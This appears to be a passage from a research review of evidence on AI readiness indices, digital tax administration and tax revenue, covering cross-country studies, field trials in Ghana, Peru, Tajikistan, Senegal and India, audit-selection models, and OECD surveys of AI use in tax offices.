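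A country's score can change even when the method stays the same and the data are correct. In the broadband example, a country with 40 subscriptions scored 0.8 when the lowest country had none. If the lowest country reached 10, that score would drop to 0.75, although the country with 40 had lost no subscribers. Adding an indicator for published AI strategies would also change scores, raising Egypt's more than Morocco's. The difference would count as progress in Egypt, even in a regression with year effects.

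The index makers had uses other than statistical research in mind. The IMF advises readers to treat its index as a rough guide to areas for improvement and not to use it for ranking, though its own officials do not always follow this advice. In *IMF sees UAE among most AI-ready economies in the Gulf*, Dayanand quoted Jihad Azour, the IMF's regional director, as placing Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE "among the best in terms of readiness". Oxford Insights does rank countries, and says governments want practical recommendations from its framework. A government can use a score to find its weaknesses even if the method changes every year, but a statistical study over several years needs a given score to mean the same thing throughout.

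### Bendob's study of Arab AI strategies

Bendob's paper on Arab AI strategies gives the most detailed breakdown of Arab countries' scores on the IMF index, though it contains no tax data. Scores for the eleven countries in the study ranged from 0.37 in Algeria to 0.63 in the UAE, with an average of 0.486. Adding Syria, Iraq and Libya, which the study left out, would lower the average to about 0.44.

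Bendob analysed the strategies using TF-IDF, which gives a term a high score if it is frequent in one document but uncommon in the others. Bendob limited the vocabulary to terms that matched the IMF's four dimensions and adjusted the scores so that long documents did not dominate. Digital infrastructure received the most emphasis, and skills and employment the least.

Bendob then grouped the countries in several ways. A map based on the wording of the strategies put nine countries together and left Kuwait and Algeria on their own. When Bendob sorted the countries by their IMF scores, Bahrain, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE formed one group, and Kuwait joined Jordan and the non-Gulf countries in the other. A third analysis, also of the scores, divided the countries into "high-tech hubs", "nascent innovators" and a single country that needed to catch up. With only eleven countries, the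 groups depend heavily on the method.

The third analysis also found that a single underlying factor accounted for 78 percent of the variation in the four dimensions. Arab countries that score well on one dimension therefore tend to score well on the others, which again suggests that the index mostly measures general development.

The paper's main finding is that better-prepared countries put less emphasis on AI preparedness in their strategies. The correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were −0.70 for digital infrastructure, −0.80 for human capital, −0.83 for innovation and −0.67 for regulation. Bendob calls this a paradox and warns the leading countries against complacency. He accepts, however, that countries with good infrastructure may have moved on to other priorities.

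The choice of documents is another possible explanation. For Algeria, Lebanon and Morocco, three of the four lowest scorers, Bendob used general digital strategies, which naturally cover digital infrastructure more than an AI strategy would. The measure of the gap between ambition and preparedness is also flawed. Bendob rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted preparedness from ambition. The best-prepared country always gets a preparedness score of 1, so its ambition score can never be higher, whatever its strategy contains.

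Bendob also calls regulation and ethics the region's weakest dimension, with an average of 0.115, although the paper's average for digital infrastructure is lower, at 0.111. The paper recommends turning ethical commitments on AI into binding law. That may be good advice, but the IMF's regulation scores are weak evidence for it, because they measure how well the legal system adapts to digital business and how well the state is governed in general. A government could pass a detailed AI law without changing its score.

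## Other cross-country studies of technology, governance and tax revenue

IMF economists have studied tax collection using much more direct measures of tax administration than an AI readiness index. They looked at whether taxpayers file online, whether officials check returns against other data and how well the administration runs. Much of this information comes from the International Survey on Revenue Administration (ISORA), a questionnaire that tax authorities answer about themselves. The estimated effects on tax collection range from almost nothing to about five percentage points of GDP, and differences in method explain much of that range.

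### Online filing and data matching

*Exploring the Adoption of Selected Digital Technologies in Tax Administration* (Nose and Mengistu, 2023) compared up to 97 countries before the pandemic. A country that scored half a point higher on a scale of electronic filing, from 0 (none) to 1 (full adoption), collected about 1.6 percent of GDP more in tax, excluding taxes on trade. Compulsory online filing had a larger estimated effect, of four to five percent of GDP depending on the tax. E-invoicing had no clear effect, but the data recorded only whether a country had such a system, not whether firms had to use it.

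The tool closest to AI in these data is large-scale data matching, in which a tax office compares returns with other records to find false figures. A half-point increase in data matching was associated with extra tax revenue of 2.8 percent of GDP. That estimate is based on only 63 countries, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5.1 percent of GDP. It is not an estimate for AI specifically, because simple fixed rules can also match records. The IGC warns that "AI" easily becomes a label for any kind of data analysis.

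It is hard to believe that compulsory online filing alone raises tax revenue by 5 percent of GDP. In the Arab countries, where tax once averaged about 10 percent of GDP, that would increase revenue by half. Nose and Mengistu treat their results as upper bounds, because governments usually introduce such tools together with new laws, staff and training, and the regression attributes their combined effect to the tool.

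Their method could also fail to remove some confounding. They used the Hausman–Taylor estimator, which keeps the differences between countries in the comparison, because tax offices' digital scores changed too slowly for ordinary fixed effects. Researchers using this estimator must decide in advance which variables are unrelated to a country's unmeasured traits, such as how far citizens trust the state. If that choice is wrong, some of the effect of trust will look like an effect of online filing.

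### Digital firms and digital governments

Tax revenue may depend as much on firms' technology as on the government's, because a firm that sells and pays electronically leaves records an inspector can check. In *Leveraging Digital Technologies in Boosting Tax Collection*, Nose, Pierri and Honda (2025) tested this with a World Bank index of business digitalization for 2014 and 2016. The index combines firms' use of websites, secure servers, download speeds and 3G coverage.

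A one-standard-deviation rise in the index, roughly the gap between an average country and a clearly more digital one, was associated with tax revenue three percentage points of GDP higher. The average country in the sample collected 16 percent of GDP in tax. However, the estimate is imprecise once the regression includes income, institutions, education and tax policy. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 6.5 points.

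In the same regression, digital government had no measurable link with revenue by itself. But firms, households and governments tend to digitalize together, and the correlations between the three measures are 0.9 or higher, so it is hard to separate their links with revenue in a regression. The result therefore doesn't show that digital government is useless. A high AI readiness score could likewise reflect firms' better records rather than anything the government does with AI.

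Such scores can change quickly, as they did in the Gulf states. According to the IMF, the UAE was the only Gulf state level with the average advanced economy on the World Bank's index of digital government at the start of the pandemic. By 2022, within the AMF's study period, most of the Gulf states were above that average.

Nose and colleagues had only two years of the business index, too few to use country fixed effects. To compare firms within the same country, they used the accounts of about 36 million firms in 56 countries from 2011 to 2020. A one-standard-deviation rise in the use of digital inputs was associated with extra tax worth 0.12 percent of turnover in advanced economies and 0.32 percent in developing ones, or about 6 and 20 percent of the tax the average firm paid.

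Nose and colleagues measured digital inputs by industry rather than by firm, and a digital industry may pay more tax because it earns more. In manufacturing, profits, size, age and country explained 87 to 98 percent of the gap in tax payments between more and less digital firms. In services, these factors left 40 to 70 percent of the gap unexplained, which could reflect better compliance. The researchers think a causal effect is likely but say they cannot establish one.

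### Well-run tax administrations

Chang, Gavin and colleagues (2020), in *Raising Tax Revenue*, asked the broader question of how much more a well-run tax administration collects. They built an index of operational strength from ISORA survey answers for 2014 to 2017. Its seven parts included autonomy, digital services, the use of data from third parties such as banks, and risk management, which means directing checks at the taxpayers most likely to underpay.

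Among emerging and low-income countries, those at the threshold of the top quarter collected 3.25 percent of GDP more in revenue than those at the threshold of the bottom quarter, other things being equal. When Chang and colleagues put all seven parts into one regression, only risk management and third-party data kept a clear link with revenue, and digital services did not. Knowing whom to check seems to have mattered more than putting forms online. That is encouraging for AI in audit selection, though a tax office can manage risk and use third-party data without AI.

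The 3.25 percent estimate is probably too high, however. Chang and colleagues first removed the influence of income, trade, oil and other changing factors, which left one number for each country's unexplained level of tax. They then compared that number with the strength of the tax administration. But the number also includes the effect of anything lasting that raises tax, such as a tradition of paying it, and countries with such a tradition may well have better tax offices. Chang and colleagues say that their analysis does not prove strict causality.

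Atsebi, Gueorguiev and Nose (2025), in *Enhancing Tax Capacity*, rebuilt the index from 193 questions, weighted according to the judgment of 30 IMF tax experts. They had data on 121 countries for 2014 to 2017 and for 2022, so they could compare each country with itself over time. With ordinary fixed effects, a rise from the lower third of the index to the upper third was associated with an increase in tax revenue of less than 0.1 percentage points of GDP, which they could not distinguish from zero. They calculated that Chang and colleagues' results implied an increase of 2.9 points for the same rise.

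The fixed-effects figure could be too low. Governments short of revenue are more likely to reform their tax offices, so reform and low revenue tend to occur together. The scores are also noisy, which tends to pull the estimate towards zero. Many scores fell in the survey's 2023 round, when its organizers checked answers more strictly, although the tax offices had probably not become worse.

To get around both problems, Atsebi and colleagues used an instrument, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause. Their instrument was the staff time the IMF had spent helping a country's tax administration two to five years earlier. They estimated how much the index rose with this help, and then how much revenue rose with the part of the index predicted by this help. By this estimate, the move from the lower to the upper third raised revenue by 1.2 percent of GDP,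 and by 1.7 percent in emerging and developing economies.

Atsebi and colleagues could not test one weakness of the instrument. A government that asks for the IMF's help may also be unusually determined to raise revenue, and may pursue evaders harder or close loopholes. The researchers controlled for changes in tax law with a database of expected revenue from tax measures that they compiled from 5,200 IMF reports with the help of a language model, but a government's determination is harder to control for.

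A rough calculation suggests that the instrument captures more than advice. One extra staff-year of help raised the index by 0.015, which, by Atsebi and colleagues' estimate, would raise revenue by about 0.12 percent of GDP. In an economy of $20 billion, that is about $25 million a year, a large amount to attribute to one adviser's work. The researchers accept that the measure probably also reflects help from other donors, who tend to support the same reforms.

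| Study | Data | Change compared | Extra tax, percentage points of GDP | Country fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose and Mengistu | 64 countries, before the pandemic | Half a point more online filing | 1.6 | No |
| Nose and colleagues | 262 observations, 2014 and 2016 | One standard deviation in business digitalization | 3 | No |
| Chang and colleagues | 64 emerging and low-income countries, 2014–2017 | Bottom to top quarter in administrative strength | 3.25 | In the first step only |
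| Atsebi and colleagues, without instrument | 121 countries, 2014–2017 and 2022 | Lower to upper third in administrative strength | Under 0.1 | Yes |
| Atsebi and colleagues, with instrument | The same | The same | 1.2 | Yes |

Only the direction of the AMF's result is known, and it matches these studies. If the AMF released its figures, the 1.2 points would be a useful comparison. Moving from the lower to the upper third takes a major reform over several years. Between 2017 and 2022 the typical country's score barely changed, and a country that improved more than three-quarters of the others did gained only 0.04 on the index, worth about 0.3 percent of GDP. If an ordinary rise in AI readiness appeared to bring in several percent of GDP, wealth or new taxes would be a more likely explanation than AI.

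### AI readiness and the quality of government

A study by Zakharkina, of Sumy State University in Ukraine, is the closest to the AMF's in period and in its measure of technology. It covers 97 countries from 2021 to 2024 and compares government AI readiness with the quality of government, as scored by the Chandler Good Government Index, rather than with tax collection.

Across countries, governments that were readier for AI also governed better. The link disappeared with country and year fixed effects. The coefficient was then slightly negative, with p-values of about 0.2, so chance could easily have produced it. Such a short panel could have missed a small effect, but the result counts against one possible explanation of the AMF's finding, that readiness quickly improves government, which then collects more tax.

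### Two accounts of technology and governance

Economists have two opposing expectations about how technology works in a badly governed country. Weak institutions may make it less effective, because inspectors and courts still have to act on what the software finds. Or technology may make up for weak institutions by taking decisions away from officials who abuse their power. For example, a firm that files online does not need to meet an inspector, so the inspector has fewer chances to ask for a bribe.

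Both accounts can be true because they describe different uses of technology. For example, software might flag returns with $10 million in unpaid tax. The table gives invented probabilities for each step towards collecting that money.

| | Strong institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector follows up the warning | 90% | 50% |
| Inspector refuses a bribe | 95% | 60% |
| Firm pays once it receives a bill | 90% | 50% |
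| Tax collected from the $10 million | $7.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Gain if better software finds another $10 million | $7.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Gain if the system bills the first $10 million automatically | $1.3 million | $3.5 million |

Better detection brings in five times as much revenue where institutions are strong as where they are weak, because every step after the warning works better. Automatic billing takes the inspector out of the process, so it helps more where inspectors are the problem. Even with automatic billing, the badly governed country collects only half of what it bills, because its courts have not improved.

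Officials can also prevent automation from working. *The Promise and Limitations of Information Technology for Tax Mobilization*, a review published by the World Bank, lists resistance by tax collectors among the obstacles to new technology, along with poor connectivity and unsupportive regulation. Inspectors who take bribes have a reason to keep dealing with taxpayers in person.

### Which account the data favour

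Cross-country data mostly suggest that technology and administrative reform raise more revenue where institutions are strong. Atsebi and colleagues tested six governance ratings, including control of corruption, the rule of law and government effectiveness. On every rating, a stronger tax administration raised revenue more in better-governed countries. Depending on the rating, 21 to 58 percent of countries had governance weak enough to put the gain below the average estimate. For up to 17 percent, the model predicted that revenue would fall, though this may be mainly a result of fitting a straight line to extreme cases.

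Control of corruption by itself had no clear link with revenue in their main regression, though fixed effects make such a link hard to detect. A study can therefore find a clear interaction without finding a direct effect of governance.

Nose and Mengistu reached a similar result for online filing. They compared the gain from moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of countries in online filing when a given supporting condition was weak (10th percentile) and when it was strong (75th percentile).

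| Supporting condition | Gain when weak, % of GDP | Gain when strong, % of GDP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, cost and skills | −2.5 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Tax staff with over five years' service | 0.6 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Tax staff relative to the labour force | 1.7 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Tax staff with a master's degree | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Tax office spending on IT | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Government effectiveness | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

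Governance made the smallest difference of the six conditions. The exact order is not reliable, because the margins of error are wide and the conditions tend to occur together. Still, the figures give little reason to single out national governance as the main obstacle. A finance minister can also hire and keep experienced auditors before national governance improves.

The evidence from Nose and colleagues is more mixed. They report that business digitalization clearly raises revenue only where digital government is above the median. But in their fullest regression, the coefficients were 0.166 above the median and 0.130 below it, each with a standard error of about 0.09. The difference could easily be chance, even though only the larger coefficient was statistically significant. A regression with an interaction term gave firmer support, with a clear effect only in countries scoring above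 0.5 on the United Nations' e-government index, about half the sample. That index measures digital services rather than the honesty of officials or how well courts work, so the result is more about two kinds of technology being complementary than about governance.

These three studies are not fully independent, either. Nose co-wrote all of them, all come from the IMF, and all use some ISORA data. Tax authorities report that data themselves, so errors in their answers could affect all three studies. For example, if well-governed countries answer the questionnaire more honestly, a given rise in their scores would reflect more real improvement. Reform would then seem to work better in those countries even if it worked equally well everywhere.

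Some results fit the opposing account. Nose and colleagues found that, among the developing countries in their data on firms, digital inputs were more strongly linked to tax payments where many businesses operate informally, outside the tax system. Atsebi and colleagues found the reverse for tax administration, with smaller gains in countries where more people are self-employed. The results probably differ because the database of firms covers companies with financial statements, which leaves out most street traders and small farmers. Technology could make registered companies in an informal economy more honest while doing little to bring in people who have never registered.

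Total revenue is also a poor measure of what technology can do about corruption. In a trial in Tajikistan that Nose and Mengistu describe, electronic filing made firms with a high risk of evasion pay more, but low-risk firms paid less, apparently because inspectors with revenue targets had been overcharging them. Overall revenue did not clearly change. In Eswatini, taxpayers who filed electronically reported much more income, but because enforcement was weak, their payments did not clearly rise. A cross-country regression would show little or no gain in either country, even though electronic filing had curbed officials' abuses in Tajikistan and revealed income in Eswatini on which the state failed to collect tax.

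## Experiments on technology in tax collection

Researchers can avoid the main weakness of the AMF's country comparison by deciding at random who gets a technology, although they cannot assign AI readiness to countries this way. If 100 tax collectors draw lots for 50 tablets, the two groups will on average have the same skills and the same mix of rich and poor streets. Any later gap in what they collect must come from the tablets or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap luck would plausibly produce.

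The usual substitute for a lottery is a staggered roll-out, in which a government extends a rule to different groups at different dates. Suppose one group of firms must use e-invoicing from 2016 and another from 2017. If declared sales in 2016 grow by 8 percent in the first group and 3 percent in the second, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that sales in both groups would have grown equally fast without the rule. Researchers can check whether sales grew equally fast in earlier years, but they cannot observe how the first group's sales would have grown in 2016 without the rule, so the evidence is weaker than a lottery's.

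Three of the most informative studies, from Ghana, Peru and Tajikistan, tested digital tools that are not AI.

### Where the extra money came from

Ghana's local governments have trouble delivering property tax bills. In *Technology and Tax Capacity*, Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022) surveyed all 216 local governments and found that the average district delivered 43 percent of its bills. Owners paid 30 percent of the bills they received. Only 27 percent of properties had a number on a named street, and one bill gave the property's location as "Opposite Presec School".

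Districts with digital maps of their properties delivered more bills and collected more per bill. But this comparison, like the AMF's, does not establish cause, and well-run districts may be more likely to buy maps. The researchers therefore ran a trial in Madina, a municipality near Accra, in March and April 2021. They randomly gave 28 of its 56 collectors a tablet with a map showing the collector's location and the property's. The tablet did not plan routes or predict who would pay. Collectors in both groups had about 145 bills each, six weeks to work through them and an 8 percent commission.

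| Average per collector after six weeks | Without tablet | With tablet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills delivered | 80.7 | 102.2 | 27% |
| Tax collected, in cedis | 829 | 1,685 | 103% |
| Tax per delivered bill, in cedis | 10.3 | 16.5 | 60% |

If each bill had brought in the same amount as before, the additional deliveries would have accounted for only about 220 of the extra 856 cedis. Most of the gain came from how collectors used the time they saved. They worked the same total hours but spent 63 percent less time on each delivery, which left more time for return visits. On those visits they learned which owners had cash and understood the tax, and they focused on those owners.

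Dzansi and colleagues found no sign that the tablets made owners trust the government more or fear enforcement. Collectors without tablets did not seem discouraged either. The researchers also fitted a model of how collectors use their time to the data. In the model, the tablet raises collections by 77 percent if collectors rearrange their work and by 46 percent if they don't. A study that counted only deliveries would have missed most of the benefit.

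The extra 856 cedis were worth only about $150 at the time. Running costs reduce the gain from 103 to 96 percent, but the 96 percent excludes the cost of building the digital property register from aerial photographs and visits. Both groups' bills came from the register, so the trial measured the effect of adding the tablet to it.

Madina is also richer and more urban than most of Ghana, and six weeks is a short time. A smaller pilot there in 2019 produced a similar gain of 79 percent, so the pandemic probably does not explain the result. The revenue figures come from the collectors' own daily reports. A separate survey of 4,334 households confirmed that more owners had paid in the tablet areas, but its estimate for deliveries was too imprecise to be conclusive.

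Electronic invoicing led firms in Peru to report more of their business and so declare more tax. An electronic invoice gives the tax authority a record of a sale that it can compare with the seller's and the buyer's returns. In *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance*, Bellon, Chang and colleagues (2019) used the staggered introduction of e-invoicing for VAT to compare firms. Declared sales, purchases and value added all rose by more than 5 percent in the first year. The effect was concentrated among smaller firms and in sectors where evasion was common, as one would expect if the invoices exposed hidden sales.

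Higher declared purchases partly offset higher declared sales, because a firm deducts the VAT on what it buys. At Peru's standard rate of 18 percent, a firm with sales of $100,000 and purchases of $60,000 owes $7,200. If both figures rise by 5 percent, it owes $7,560, which is $360 more even though its declared sales rose by $5,000.

The treasury may not receive even that amount soon. Bellon and colleagues report that shortcomings in Peru's VAT refund system limited the gain in collection. In general, a firm with unused VAT credits can set them against a new bill instead of paying cash. A finance minister should therefore ask whether a reported gain from e-invoicing is in declared sales, tax owed or tax received.

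The International Growth Centre's *When enforcement goes digital* (2026) estimates the effect of e-invoicing in Peru at 10 to 15 percent by the fourth year. Comparisons between firms become less reliable over such a period. Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2022), in *Digitalization and Tax Compliance Spillovers*, found that firms were more likely to adopt e-invoicing voluntarily if their trading partners had to use it, especially if those partners were customers. Some firms in the comparison group were therefore already using e-invoicing, which would tend to make its measured effect too small. In Rwanda, by contrast, e-invoicing by itself had little impact, according to the International Growth Centre.

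### Bribes and meetings with officials

The clearest evidence on corruption comes from the trial in Tajikistan, whose mixed effect on revenue Nose and Mengistu described. Firms there used to submit their monthly declarations to tax officials in person. Okunogbe and Pouliquen trained randomly chosen firms to file online and helped them do so, as they explain in *Using Technology to Improve Governance*, an early account of the trial.

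*Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (Okunogbe and Pouliquen, 2022) reports that electronic filing cut the time firms spent on taxes by 40 percent. The experiment gave some firms training and practical help with filing online. Among firms that had been more likely to evade taxes, those that received the help paid twice as much tax as similar firms that did not, so officials had apparently been lenient with these firms before. Tax payments seem to have fallen among the other firms that received help, and these firms also paid fewer bribes. A government that ordered everyone to file online without such help might see smaller effects.

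In Ghana, bribery seems to have increased. About 25 percent of households in areas with tablets thought that collectors asked for unofficial payments or pocketed tax money, compared with 14 percent in areas without them. The survey asked indirectly, about collectors in the area, so these figures reflect perceptions, not a count of bribes. The estimated increase in bribes was much smaller than the increase in tax. An increase in bribery is still plausible because collectors with tablets had more time for visits and their supervisors did not watch them more closely.

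The two trials probably had different results because online filing removed a monthly meeting between taxpayers and officials, whereas the tablets led to more and longer meetings. If so, AI that chooses whom to audit would do little by itself to reduce bribery, because inspectors would still visit taxpayers.

### How a model learns whom to audit

A tax authority can use a statistical model to select returns for audit. An analyst fits the model to past audits, using each taxpayer's original return and the auditor's finding, to identify features that tend to go with underpayment, such as unusually high expenses for a firm's size. The model then scores every new return, and the authority audits as many of the highest-scoring returns as its staff can handle.

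*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) simulates this procedure for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The researchers trained models on research audits from 2010 to 2014, ranked taxpayers by their predicted probability of misreporting, and selected the top 0.644 percent. That was the average audit rate in those years and comes to about 1.1 million audits.

The ranking of taxpayers for audit depends on what the tax authority has the model predict. Auditing a taxpayer with an 80 percent chance of owing another $500 would bring in $400 on average, before the cost of the audit. Auditing one with a 10 percent chance of owing another $50,000 would bring in $5,000. The first taxpayer ranks higher if the model predicts the chance of misreporting, but lower if it predicts expected revenue.

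The IRS runs its research audits on a random sample, so they cover all kinds of taxpayers. Many tax authorities have no such sample and know the true outcome only for taxpayers their inspectors chose to audit. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome that a model learns from.

In an invented example of how it can mislead, a tax authority oversees 2,000 builders and 8,000 online shops. Its inspectors know the building trade and have mostly audited builders. The few shops they audited were large and had professional accountants.

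| | Builders | Online shops |
|---|---|---|
| Past audits | 200 | 10 |
| Evaders found | 60 | 1 |
| Evasion rate in the audit records | 30% | 10% |
| True evasion rate, which the authority does not know | 30% | 40% |

A model trained on these records assigns all 100 available audits to builders and finds about 30 evaders, whereas 100 audits of online shops would have found about 40. Next year's records will then contain another 100 builders and no more shops, so the model's estimate for builders will become more precise while its estimate for shops stays wrong. The model will still look very accurate on past cases, because nearly all of them are builders.

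Suppose the authority instead reserves 20 of the 100 audits for randomly chosen shops. On average, it would find eight evaders among them, enough to cast serious doubt on the 10 percent figure. In this example, the random audits find at least as much as the targeted audits they replace. More often they find less, and the authority accepts the loss in exchange for better information.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports that, in simulations for the IRS, a random sample of 10 percent can cut the bias in estimates for the whole population by a factor of more than 2.5.

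Without random audits, an analyst can extrapolate from audited taxpayers to similar unaudited ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states that, for this to work, the choice of whom to examine must be unrelated to the hidden outcome among people who look the same in the data. Tax inspectors easily break this condition. If an inspector audits one of two apparently identical restaurants because a former employee reported it, the audited restaurant is a poor guide to the other.

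Officials in Delhi were looking for shell companies, and their records were even less informative. The data described in *Who's bogus?* (2018) identified only the shell companies they had caught. Any other company could have been genuine or an undetected shell, so the model had no confirmed examples of genuine firms.

Pakistan is a useful exception because its government selected audits entirely at random for several years. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used the country's income tax returns to compare several kinds of model, including neural networks. They estimated how much tax an audit recovers at once, how it changes what the taxpayer pays in later years, and what it costs. Under this method, an audit that recovers little can still be worthwhile if the taxpayer declares more afterwards. The study is a simulation on past data, so it doesn't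 test whether inspectors would carry out the audits a model selects.

### Algorithms and officials in Senegal

*How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in Senegal, where tax inspectors had always chosen which firms to audit. From 2018, the researchers worked with the tax administration to select about half of the audits by a risk score instead.

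The score was a fixed formula that inspectors could understand, and the researchers chose not to use machine learning. Part of the formula compared a firm's tax return with outside records. For example, a firm that declares $1 million in sales should not have received $1.5 million in government payments. The other part flagged firms that differed sharply from similar ones. The researchers ranked firms within comparable groups and put those with the highest scores on the audit list.

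For full audits, in which a team visits the firm, each tax unit chose half the cases and the rest were selected using the score. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, inspectors chose 45 percent of the cases, another 45 percent were selected using the score, and the remaining 10 percent were picked at random.

Inspectors selected audits better than an algorithm did, according to the revised results in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025). Officials were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm selected than those the inspectors selected. The algorithm's audits also detected 47 percent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

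The algorithm had limited data because outside records, such as customs data and government payments, covered only about 28 percent of taxpayers. In *No Taxation without Administration*, a review of research on developing countries, Jensen and Weigel (2026) argue that many of these countries still cannot obtain this kind of information because their economies are largely informal and their states weak. Inspectors could fill in some of the missing information from experience. According to the early draft, they also chose larger firms, with 50 to 80 percent more revenue on average, where a successful audit is likely to yield more.

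The audits selected by the algorithm may have yielded less partly because inspectors put less effort into them. The same inspectors carried out both kinds of audit and could work harder on the cases they had chosen themselves, since the trial did not change their pay or career prospects. The result is therefore a poor measure of the algorithm's accuracy, though it is a realistic test of what happens when a tax office gives its staff a computer-generated list of cases.

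Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. This result is calculated from the trial's data, because nobody used such an algorithm to choose the audits.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The 2022 draft found no clear difference in the payments demanded once an audit had started. In September 2025, Bachas and colleagues reported that the algorithm's audits detected 89 percent less evasion, but they later revised the figure to 47 percent. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in a World Bank review of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code and reproduced every table and chart in the main part of the paper. This makes a simple calculation error unlikely, but it can't show which measure of evasion is best.

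Another trial in Senegal had the opposite result. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied a new property tax register in Dakar, the capital. They varied how much property valuations relied on officials or on an algorithm, and compared them with those of professional assessors. The algorithm was more accurate and fairer. The officials' errors came from limited knowledge rather than from deals with owners. Taxpayers who faced the same bill did not mind whether an algorithm had set it.

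It is reasonable to expect more from algorithms in property valuation than in audit selection, at least where tax offices have few outside records. A property's price depends largely on its size, location and building materials, which are all visible. Firms try to hide evasion, and an experienced inspector may know about it from sources that no database contains.

### From detection to payment

Machine learning looks more promising for audits where records are better. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* estimates the effect of replacing the least promising 10 percent of Italian audits with the same number chosen by an algorithm. Detected evasion would rise by as much as 38 percent, but the amount taxpayers pay back would rise by 29 percent. The researchers calculated both figures from existing data, and the paper doesn't report a trial in which auditors followed the algorithm.

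A field trial in India shows that the gap between detecting tax fraud and collecting the money can be wide. The trial targeted bogus firms, which exist only on paper and sell fake invoices that real businesses use to claim VAT deductions. For *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning model on several years of tax returns from one Indian state. Inspectors then visited firms the model flagged, while the researchers held back a randomly selected group for comparison.

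The model was good at finding firms that did not exist, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of fraudulent registrations officials cancelled or the tax they recovered. Barwahwala and colleagues attribute this to selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's procedures. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* adds that the model was trained on indicators that only imperfectly matched legally punishable violations, and that auditors lacked the resources to follow up.

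Bogus firms may also be a poor source of money, since they exist only on paper and have few assets to seize. Ecuador's tax authority instead pursued the real businesses that were their customers. Within three months, the customers it had identified paid $20.6 million in back taxes, an increase of 81 percent, according to the International Growth Centre. A better model might find more such customers, but much of the return came from pursuing businesses that could pay.

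AI can also save money without raising more tax. In Paraguay, a risk algorithm selects which imported goods customs officers should inspect. The International Growth Centre reports that the share of inspections that find fraud rises from 18 to 73 percent, with about 70 percent fewer full inspections. At those rates, officers who used to find 18 frauds in 100 inspections would find about 22 in 30. Most of the benefit comes from sparing honest importers an inspection, and little of it would appear in a tax-to-GDP ratio.

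### One country's trial and 114 countries

These trials tested specific tools in individual tax offices, not the AI readiness of whole countries, so their results neither confirm nor refute the AMF's finding.

A large effect in a trial can be too small to detect in national figures. Suppose a country collects 15 percent of GDP in tax and audits bring in 3 percent of that revenue, or 0.45 percent of GDP. If machine learning raised the yield of every audit programme by 29 percent, the Italian estimate for money paid back, total tax would rise by 0.13 percent of GDP. The full effect could be larger, because firms that feared the new audits might voluntarily declare more.

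Trials also take place where a government agrees to let researchers assign a tool at random and measure what its officials do. Such governments may be unusually open to reform, and officials who know that researchers are watching may behave better than usual. Madina's collectors also earned a commission on every payment. Collectors on a fixed salary might use the time a tablet saves to work shorter hours.

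The effect of governance is the hardest to generalize from one country to another. In Senegal, the property valuation algorithm did well and the audit algorithm did badly, although the national ratings for corruption and the rule of law were the same for both. Details of the task, the data and the staff can evidently matter more than a country's overall rating. Researchers would have to run the same trial in many countries to find out whether better governance raises the return on AI. Ten such trials might involve thousands of firms but would provide only ten national governance ratings to compare.

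## AI in working tax administrations

Most tax administrations in advanced and larger emerging economies now report using AI. The OECD's latest comparative survey, *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), reports that 69 percent of administrations used AI in 2023 and another 24 percent were introducing it. Only 9 percent used it in 2016.

The survey covers 58 national administrations, 54 of which belong to the OECD's Forum on Tax Administration, which brings together the heads of tax authorities. The others are Morocco, Thailand and the EU countries outside the Forum. Saudi Arabia and Morocco are the only Arab countries among the 58. The IGC cites a lower figure for AI use, 48.5 percent, from an OECD inventory of tax technology, presumably because the inventory also includes many developing countries.

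Tax administrations report their own use of AI in these surveys, and the OECD does not formally validate their answers. An administration can truthfully say it uses AI whether it scores every tax return with it or has one small model in one department. Each also decides for itself whether an older statistical model counts as AI. The figures show how many administrations report using AI, but not how much they use it.

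### What tax administrations use AI for

A separate OECD survey of the 54 Forum members in 2024 asked about specific uses of AI. The OECD's *Compliance management* (2025), a chapter of the main report, puts the share using AI to detect evasion and fraud at 74.4 percent and the share using it for risk assessment at 64.1 percent. These can't be shares of all 54 members, because no whole number out of 54 gives 74.4 percent. They fit 29 and 25 out of 39, and 39 of 54 is 72 percent, which matches the "more than 70%" of members that use AI according to the OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives* (2025). The other percentages, which appear in *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations*, slides by OECD adviser Stenbøg (2026), also fit a base of 39.

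| Use of AI | Share of AI users | Implied number | Share of all 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting evasion and fraud | 74.4% | 29 | 54% |
| Risk assessment | 64.1% | 25 | 46% |
| Virtual assistants | 59% | 23 | 43% |
| Helping officials make decisions | 43.6% | 17 | 31% |
| Recommending actions | 41% | 16 | 30% |

On this reading, slightly fewer than half of the members use AI to assess risk, although the OECD says that most members use AI in each of the first two ways.

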